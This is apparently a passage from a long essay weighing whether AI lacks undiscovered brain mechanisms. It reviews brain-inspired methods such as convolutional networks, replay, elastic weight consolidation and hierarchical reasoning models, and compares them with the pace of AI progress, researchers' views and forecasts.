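| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are rough, partly because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. By comparison, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, and he expects a longer wait for AI than many forecasters do.

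If AI arrived that much earlier, whole-brain emulation could come sooner too. Software already does most of the tracing that White's team did with coloured pens, and better AI could cut the cost of proofreading further. It would help less with measuring what synapses and chemicals do in a living brain, which still requires experiments on animals.

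## What happened when ideas from the brain were put into AI

Neuroscientists expect copying a whole human brain to take decades, but AI researchers have long borrowed single ideas from brains. If AI lacks brain mechanisms it needs, adding one should make a clear difference, so the results of this borrowing test that claim fairly directly.

In their paper on the embodied Turing test, Zador and his co-authors called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. Samuel Gershman, a Harvard researcher who studies both brains and AI, disputed this kind of history in 2024. He accepts that brains loosely inspired AI researchers but argues that ideas mostly flowed the other way, from engineering and mathematics into neuroscience. He examined two often-cited examples, convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning.

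### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond only to light in one small part of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this idea into an artificial network, the neocognitron. Yann LeCun and colleagues produced the first practical version in 1989, using backpropagation to train it to read handwritten digits.

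In a convolutional network, the unit at row $i$ and column $j$ sees only a small patch of the image $x$:

$$y_{ij} = f\Big(\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b} + c\Big)$$

The network uses the same weights $w_{ab}$ at every position, so it needs far fewer of them. For example, a patch 5 pixels square fits into an image 28 pixels square in $24 \times 24 = 576$ places. If each place had its own weights, the network would need 14,400 of them, but with sharing it needs 25. It can then learn from fewer examples, and once it can detect a pen stroke in one corner, it can detect the same stroke anywhere.

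Engineers made convolutional networks practical by ignoring the biology and assuming that receptive fields are shifted copies of one another. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradict that assumption. The fields in their 1959 paper ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and many were lopsided in different ways. Most of the neurons responded to only one eye, but nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel added that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

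This does not show that engineers would have thought of small receptive fields without Hubel and Wiesel, though they might have, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing. Later work suggests that the borrowed structure matters most when data are scarce. In 2020 Google researchers found that vision transformers, which have much less of that structure built in, did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

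### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton and Barto wanted to explain how animals learn as well as to build machines that learn, but Gershman argues that the animal data were not enough to suggest their temporal-difference algorithm. He compared two of their publications on animal conditioning, a 1981 paper and a 1990 book chapter. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the algorithm. Between the two publications, Sutton and Barto had worked out exactly what problem a system that learns from reward has to solve. The dopamine recordings that match the algorithm came after both publications.

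The comparison is good evidence that the data were not enough, but weaker evidence that they did not help. Animal experiments had shown that learners come to respond to earlier and earlier signs of a reward, and a theorist who knows this has a better idea of what a solution should do.

Gershman argues more generally that nobody can discover a principle just by recording neurons. Neuroscientists used Fourier analysis to describe vision and information theory to describe neural codes, but they did not discover either by watching neurons fire. They needed the theory first to know what to look for. The microprocessor experiment supports his argument, because its analyses went wrong mainly because they lacked a theory.

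### What defenders can still claim

Gershman accepts that inspiration from the brain could hardly be anything but loose, and engineers may have been right to leave out biological details. But the claim that neuroscience drove AI means almost nothing if every resemblance counts as inspiration. Counting only some resemblances means deciding which biological details matter, and that again requires a theory of the computation.

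A better reply is that the neural network itself came from the brain. Writing in Science in 2019, Shimon Ullman described deep networks as a highly reductionist model of the cortex's circuitry that had led to remarkable successes. Almost every leading AI system is such a network, so this one borrowing may matter more than all the others. But this history fits poorly with the missing-mechanism claim, because AI gained from a very simple account of neurons that scientists already had in the 1940s and didn't have to wait for a new discovery.

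Current defenders of borrowing ideas from the brain concede that not every advance in AI came from doing so. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) traces the attention mechanism in language models to the concept of attention in human psychology, but says that AI researchers discovered the value of predicting the next token independently, while neuroscientists were looking for prediction signals in the brain. Rao, Sathish and colleagues think AI still lacks three things that brains have: a close link between prediction and action, a hierarchy of reusable parts, and memory for single episodes. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* adds energy efficiency and the ability to balance several goals. These proposals are reasonable but still need testing.

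Gershman suggests using neuroscience as a check instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, that suggests the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like AI. He debated the question with the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield on the podcast Brain Inspired, in the episode *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*. One speaker compared ideas from neuroscience to seeds and added, "Not all of them are going to scale." Researchers have built several of these ideas into working systems and measured the results.

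### A model of visual cortex in front of an image network

Image-recognition networks make mistakes that people do not. Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate a tiny change to each pixel that makes the network label a picture of a dog as a toaster, even though the picture looks unchanged to a person. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues tested whether networks would make fewer of these mistakes if they copied the primary visual cortex more faithfully.

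The researchers replaced the first layers of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a fixed model of this brain area. The model's filters had the range of sizes and orientations that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys, and it added random noise to its responses, as real neurons do. They then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet in the usual way. They compared it with the original network and with one trained on altered pictures, the usual defence, known as adversarial training.

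| Network | Ordinary pictures | Blurred or otherwise degraded pictures | Pictures altered to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| With adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| With the model of visual cortex | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

The model of visual cortex protected the network about as well as adversarial training did, with a much smaller loss of ordinary accuracy. It barely helped with degraded pictures. The model's noise was especially important against deliberate attacks. Engineers can add noise without knowing anything about monkey brains, but in this case they got a good result by following the biology.

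Marques and other colleagues later combined several versions of the front end, and in 2024 added a model of the retina and thalamus, with further gains. Meanwhile, developers made image networks much better with unusual pictures by giving them more data. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, matched ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also recognised 60% of sketches of the same objects, compared with 25% for a larger ResNet. This much data did not protect CLIP from deliberate attacks, the problem the cortical model had helped with most.

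### Replay and protected synapses

Training a neural network on a new task can erase what it learned earlier, because the training changes weights that the earlier task depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Brains may avoid it by replaying old experiences and by making the synapses that hold important memories harder to change. Both mechanisms have counterparts in AI.

Replay has been very useful. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned to play 49 Atari games. It stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, rather than only on what was on the screen at that moment. When the researchers removed only replay, the score in Breakout fell from 317 to 10. In four other games, the program scored between 2.6 and 7 times as much with replay as without it.

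Hassabis and colleagues count experience replay among neuroscience's contributions to AI, but it is less clear which field had the idea first. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 so that a learning program could use each experience more than once. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats in 1994. But there were earlier theories and hints of replay in the brain, so the idea can't be credited entirely to either field.

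The attempt to protect important synapses had a more direct source in biology. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation. After the first task, their method estimates how important each weight is. While the network learns the second task, it minimises

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2$$

where $w_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose that a weight is now 1 and the new task, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, would move it to 3. If $\lambda F$ is 9, the weight settles at 1.2. If $\lambda F$ is 0.1, it moves to about 2.8.

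The method helped a single network keep playing ten Atari games that it had learned in turn, though not as well as ten separate networks. In 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias demonstrated a serious weakness in it, using networks that learned handwritten digits two at a time. The method raised accuracy from 87% to 99% when the networks were given the pair each digit came from. But when they had to identify each digit from all ten, accuracy was 20% with or without the method, because they recognised only the last pair. On that test, a network that replayed self-generated images of old digits reached 91%, compared with 98% for one that learned all ten together.

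Replay has also worked at larger scale. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated language models of up to 10 billion weights with new text. They mixed in some of the old text and adjusted the size of the training steps, and the updated models matched ones retrained from scratch on all the text, with much less computing. This works well for a company that has kept its old data, but it is less like what a brain does, since a brain has no exact record of its past to train on.

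Newer methods often rely on other ideas. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Ordinary further training on new facts cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, while their method cut it by only 11%. In 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reduced forgetting by training a model on what it would say with a worked example in view. The memory slots resemble protected synapses, but neither method came from a new finding about the brain. Both still fall far short of a person's ability to keep learning for decades.

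### Worm wiring for swimming and driving

Animals are born with wiring that suits their bodies, whereas a robot's network usually starts from a generic design. In 2022 Nikhil Bhattasali, Zador and Tatiana Engel tested whether a natural circuit makes a better starting point. They translated the circuit that *C. elegans* uses for crawling and swimming into a small artificial network and used it to control a simulated swimmer made of jointed segments.

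The worm-like network swam fairly well before any training. It then needed much less practice than a generic network and had far fewer parameters, but ended up only about as good. When the researchers tested parts of the design, they found that requiring each neuron to either excite or inhibit the others, never both, was crucial for learning. Good starting weights accounted for much of the early skill. A 2024 version for four-legged robots gave a similar result.

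In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues used a looser form of the worm's organisation to keep a car in its lane. The steering network had 19 neurons and 253 synapses, and it handled noisy images better than much larger networks. An ordinary convolutional network processed the camera images first, so the worm-like part had the easier task.

Both experiments support Zador's view that inherited wiring makes learning faster. But the generic swimmer caught up with enough practice, which is easy to provide in a simulator. The head start matters more for an animal, which has to survive its first day, or for a robot that must learn in the real world. Neither study shows whether the benefit extends to the much larger circuits that people use for planning or language.

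### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most thoroughly tested recent transplant is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based it on evidence that higher areas of the cortex work over longer timescales than lower ones. It has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast module, meant for detailed work. It solves a puzzle as follows:

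1. The fast module updates its state $z_L$ several times, using the puzzle $x$ and the slow module's state: $z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x)$.
2. The slow module then updates once: $z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$.
3. After a few such cycles, the model reads an answer from the slow state.
4. It keeps both states and repeats the whole process, up to 16 times, to improve the answer. During training, it gets a correction after every round.

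With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about inferring how one coloured grid turns into another. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Many readers took this as a success for brain-inspired design.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested the model on hidden tasks and examined how its parts affected its score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which is impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it scored within about five points of the original, although they had not tuned it and it used less computing. The repeated rounds of correction mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score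 by 13 points, and going to eight doubled it.

Much of the remaining success came from training on the test puzzles' own worked examples. When ARC Prize left all the other puzzles out of the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The model also identifies each puzzle by a code that must appear in its training data, so, unlike a person, it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training.

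Wang and colleagues also compared the rounds of correction to rhythms that control when the brain learns. But ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier engineering design, already had a similar loop. The experiment counts against the two-module hierarchy as the source of the model's success, but leaves open how much the developers drew on ideas from the brain for the rest.

### A simpler successor

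*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, dropped the biological reasoning and introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. The model uses one small network to update both a slow state and a fast state. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as scratch work, so neither needs to be called a level of a hierarchy.

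Accuracy on hard Sudokus rose from 55.0% to 87.4%. Restoring two separate networks in the new model lowered it to 82.4%. Changing the method of credit assignment accounted for much more of the gain. Wang and colleagues had trained their model by sending errors back through only the last step of each module, partly to save memory and partly because they thought the brain was unlikely to send errors back through a long history. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used that shortcut in the new model, accuracy fell by about 31 points, to 56.5%.

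Other researchers also found little benefit from separate modules. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module, gave its layers to the fast one, and got similar results. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that an ordinary transformer that repeatedly updated a single state solved slightly more Sudokus than the original model. Networks that did not refine their answers did much worse. The modules' roles also varied by task. In Sudoku the slow state held the developing solution, as the designers intended, but in mazes the fast state held the unfinished route.

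In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Separate modules were slightly better at Sudoku, and shared ones were better at mazes. Their own model, which shares one network between a fast and a slow state, solved 98.4% of the Sudokus and 59.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They attribute the improvement mostly to better training and to limits on how far the state can move in one step.

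### The same hierarchy in language models

All these results come from small models and puzzles, and a hierarchy might become more useful in a larger system. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that it does in *HRM-Text*. They trained a billion-parameter language model with fast and slow modules for about $1,500, and compared it with transformers that used about the same amount of computing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, it scored 60.7%, compared with 53.2% for a transformer of the same size and 56.7% for one three times larger.

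The model's high score came more from how it handled instructions than from its hierarchy. It learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, did not have to predict the instructions, and could read each one in both directions. When the researchers made only the last two changes to an ordinary transformer that already learned from such pairs, its score rose from 40.6% to 53.2%. Adding the hierarchy raised the score by another 7.6 points, which is still substantial. Part of that gain comes from reusing the same layers several times, but on DROP, a reading test, a transformer that looped without a hierarchy scored 76.2%, compared with 82.2% for the hierarchical model. The company that invented the design ran these comparisons, and the model is small by current standards.

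Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, independently tested a similar design with about 1.2 billion parameters. A model with fast and slow modules reached a prediction loss of 4.18, while one that repeated a single block stayed near 7.6. A loss of 4.18 is equivalent to choosing among about 65 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.6 to choosing among about 2,000. This large gap may overstate the benefit of hierarchy. Wang and colleagues successfully trained a looped model without a hierarchy, so the poor result may reflect the particular loop Han used. With equal settings, Han's hierarchical model also did slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer, with a loss of 4.90 against 4.70. All the tests used one collection of text.

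Separate fast and slow modules improve performance on puzzles only slightly. They may help language models, but nobody has tested them in models close to the size of the leading systems.

### When a borrowed mechanism makes no difference

When a mechanism copied from the brain fails to improve an AI system, the mechanism may be useless to AI, or the engineers may have copied it badly. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that their two modules are abstractions and do not correspond to particular brain rhythms. Even an accurate copy may need other brain mechanisms to work. For example, feedback connections may help the cortex only in combination with the cortex's own learning rule, in which case they would not help a network trained by backpropagation.

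How much a failure should count depends on the quality of the copy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a mechanism would help AI, and that a useless mechanism would seem to help in 5% of experiments. If a rough copy of a useful mechanism would help only 30% of the time, a failed experiment lowers the 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%$$

If the copy were good enough to help 90% of the time, the same failure would lower the probability to about 10%. Most copies of brain mechanisms have been rough, so most failures should change our minds only a little.

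There is a good example among the successors of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got rid of the separate fast and slow states, but let each number in a single state change at its own speed:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s + x)$$

This leaves out a step that rescales the state. A number with $a = 1$ keeps only the network's latest output. One with $a = 1/49$ changes slowly, so an output from 30 steps ago still has about 54% of the weight of the latest one. The model uses only the slower half of the numbers to produce its answer.

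When every number changed at full speed, the model solved 99% of its training Sudokus but only 55% of new ones. It solved 82% of the new ones when every number changed at the same moderate speed, and 91% when the speeds varied widely. Varying the speeds therefore added about nine percentage points, though the researchers trained only two models for each setting. A range of speeds may also be closer to the brain than two modules are, since Rao and colleagues cite evidence that timescales form a hierarchy across the cortex, with higher areas working more slowly.

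The idea of several timescales was useful, even though the first attempt to copy it added little. Glass and colleagues found the better version by adapting a kind of averaging that engineers had used in other networks for years, without needing a new discovery about the cortex. They say it helps by stopping a small model from memorising its training puzzles.

When copying a brain mechanism into an AI system fails to help, the mechanism's defenders can always blame the copy, so they need to say in advance which features a fair copy must have and what it should improve. Dapello and colleagues came close to doing this by taking their filters from published measurements and testing a specific weakness of image networks. Nobody can design such a test for an unidentified mechanism, because nobody knows what to copy. Experiments so far have tried only mechanisms that neuroscientists had already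 described, so their mixed results are weaker evidence about any that remain to be found.

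## How fast AI has advanced without the missing mechanisms

The missing-mechanism claim can be tested against the pace of AI progress, even though nobody can add an unidentified mechanism to an AI system. If AI lacks a mechanism that more data and computing cannot replace, progress should stall in the abilities that depend on it until somebody finds the mechanism or an equivalent. If scores on those abilities instead keep rising as developers add data and computing, a shortage of data and computing is the simpler explanation for AI's remaining weaknesses.

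Every AI system is bad at something, so the prediction that missing brain mechanisms will hold AI back can be tested fairly only if its defenders say in advance which abilities will be affected. Allen and Greaves did so in 2011, when they expected the lack of a deep science of cognition to hold back intelligent software in general.

### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the claim. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

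Developers can train models on problems that resemble a test, but an open problem has no known answer to learn. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) he writes that such prophecies "have come true".

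AI models acquired mathematical insight, or a substitute for it, without any reported new discovery about the brain, although this ability once seemed likely to need something special in the human brain. The models needed far more practice than a mathematician does, so their success is evidence about human-level AI but little evidence about human-like AI.

### Two changes of pace

Progress has also sped up on broader measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of trend on four measures of ability and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

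One of the three measures, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that this length doubled every 7 months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Among recent models, it doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew by a factor of nearly 11 a year.

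Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours whatever led to success. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Reinforcement learning owes something to experiments on animals, but those were published decades ago.

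The second change concerns pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Progress at this stage nearly stalled at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the pretrained model for GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than the one for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

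The stall ended in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity, the average loss per token, fell by about 0.022 a year until that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that loss, or the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally uncertain. It therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

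gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements at once and use computing power that had been waiting for them. gw does not claim to be certain. But if this is right, ordinary engineering ended the nearest thing to a stall in recent AI, and someone who had blamed a missing brain mechanism in 2025 would have been wrong.

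The factor of seven comes from OpenAI's measurements of loss on a small amount of its own code, and does not measure how much faster AI became more capable. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Two indices of overall ability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use many tokens of output.

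### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI does less well on real work than on tests. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its researchers' AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, complete them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

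Agents still fail at most of these tasks, but in seven months their odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If agents lacked something essential for long tasks, their odds should have risen less on the longer ones. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give agents, since the mix of tasks changed during the year.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. A missing mechanism could explain this gap only if writing serving code needs an ability that monitoring does not. A more likely explanation is that warning signs in a training run are fairly familiar, while serving code has to be correct and fast, on specialised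 hardware and inside a large private codebase.

People also still direct much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. That small share is hard to interpret, because a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out and researchers may prefer to make the decisions themselves.

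### Work that no program can mark

Agents do worst on tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. They asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

METR found a similar weakness in a contest to speed up the training of an AI model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and found no real progress. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but called most of them parameter tweaking. METR (2026) also warns that agents might solve many textbook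 problems well but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods leading companies use.

Weak feedback explains much of this. Suppose training a skill takes a million attempts. Having a program mark them at a tenth of a cent each would cost $1,000, while having experts spend an hour on each at $100 an hour would cost $100 million, and the experts would often disagree. Epoch AI likewise found that progress accelerated mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

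But a doctoral student learns to recognise a promising idea from detailed comments on perhaps a few dozen drafts, not a million marked attempts, so the human brain must get more out of weak feedback than current training methods do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested to Patel in November 2025 that emotions help. They may act as a value function, a running prediction of how well things will turn out, like the $V$ in temporal-difference learning. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

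This fits Marblestone's view that the brain's advantage lies in its reward and loss functions. So both explanations may be right. AI improves slowly at open-ended work because good feedback is scarce, and people may cope with that scarcity through a mechanism that nobody has fully described. Developers could still get around the scarcity by training models to judge such work. If this approach succeeds, AI should improve quickly at open-ended work wherever the judges are good.

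### Learning on the job

A model that learns a company's habits one day usually doesn't retain them the next, unless someone saved notes for it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack such basic learning abilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam measures how much harder a real workplace is than a benchmark. He converts benchmark scores into the length of task that the best models of September 2026 should complete 80% of the time, and gets 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure for real work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. When Naam compares the benchmark and internal figures for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

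A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas a task at work depends on things colleagues have learned over months. This may account for part of the gap. But some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible, and success is harder to judge at work, so Naam's figures do not isolate the effect of learning.

A more direct test is CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026. It gives a model documents containing unfamiliar rules or facts and sets tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models solved 17% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 24%. Those models are now old, and the test covers only the first half of learning on the job, since the model doesn't have to retain anything after the task.

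Cost may explain why developers have not made models learn from each user. A company serves millions of customers with a single set of weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a separate copy for each of ten million customers would fill ten million terabytes. Storing only the changes would take far less space, but the company would have to check millions of slightly different models for errors and unsafe behaviour. Developers also have less reason to keep training an old model as long as a much better general one appears every few months.

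Even so, a missing mechanism is more plausible for lifelong learning than for anything else in AI's recent record. No published method comes close to people's ability to keep learning for decades, and neuroscientists cannot yet explain in detail how the brain does it. A better method would also be very valuable, so the gap is unlikely to be due to a complete lack of effort.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

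Robots have improved more slowly than chatbots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household chores in simulated homes, the winning entry earned 26% of the available credit. A year later, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would become able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

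Robots may mainly lack training data. No collection of recorded hand movements is comparable to the text on the internet, and a robot has to practise in real time. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. Its training included about 400 hours of recordings from robots in around 100 homes. The robot did better in new homes as the company added more homes to the training data, and with about 100 it did roughly as well as one trained in the test homes. The main difficulty left was doing the chores well even in a familiar home.

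For comparison, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, 40 times longer than those recordings. But the child has not spent that time in a hundred kitchens, and most four-year-olds can still find the spoons in an unfamiliar one. The experiments on newborn chicks suggest that animals inherit something that helps them in unfamiliar surroundings. Robots also lack good skin, and they break things when they fail. These known problems would slow progress in robotics even if robots had a perfect copy of the brain's learning rule.

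Slow adoption can also look like slow progress. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Price similarly slows the adoption of agents for office work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. Few employers would pay that much, however capable the agents are.

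### What researchers think is missing

Several prominent researchers agree that current AI systems lack something important. They disagree about what it is, and few are waiting for neuroscientists to find it.

Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end. In his view, they imitate what people say, have no real goals, and do not learn from what happens to them. He thought understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Yet his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computing keep beating methods built on ideas about how people think. He is trying to design the missing learning algorithm.

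Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions without predicting every detail. He argues that language models train on the wrong kind of data. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, a four-year-old has taken in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

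which is about as much as all the text a large model reads. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the two totals are not really comparable. But if LeCun is right, AI needs a different training objective and more video, and engineers can work on both without new findings about the brain.

Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents that work like a good employee. He listed continual learning among the things current agents lacked, and had found coding agents of little use for one of his more unusual projects. By the end of December, agents were writing about 80% of his code. He had changed his mind about coding agents, but this does not show that he gave up the ten-year estimate.

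Sutskever comes closest to the missing-mechanism claim. He told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do, and that evolution's head start does not fully explain the gap. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but people also quickly learn to write software, which their ancestors never did. He concluded that people may have a better learning algorithm. He expected machines to learn as well as people in five to twenty years, and said he had ideas about how to build them. Soon after the interview he added that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

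Sutskever's version is harder to refute because it is compatible with nearly everything that happened in 2026. It also drops the prediction of a general stall, leaving a claim about how AI learns. Tests of learning from little experience are better evidence for or against that claim than mathematics scores are.

Other researchers think the main ingredients are already in place. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, named three in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*: transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on very large amounts of data.

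### Forecasts and surveys

Patel, who interviewed several of these critics, has changed his own forecast, largely because he watched AI advance in verifiable subjects. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks models don't learn as people do, but he thinks AI can speed up AI research despite that weakness, and that the research will then remove it.

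Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers, in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents answered before it was clear what reasoning models could do. The question did not cover what else was needed, so a respondent might have had in mind a brain mechanism, logical reasoning, a better training objective or a robot body.

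In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 experts what would contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several answers. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The margins were small, but the experts slightly underrated the last three, which went on to produce most of the progress.

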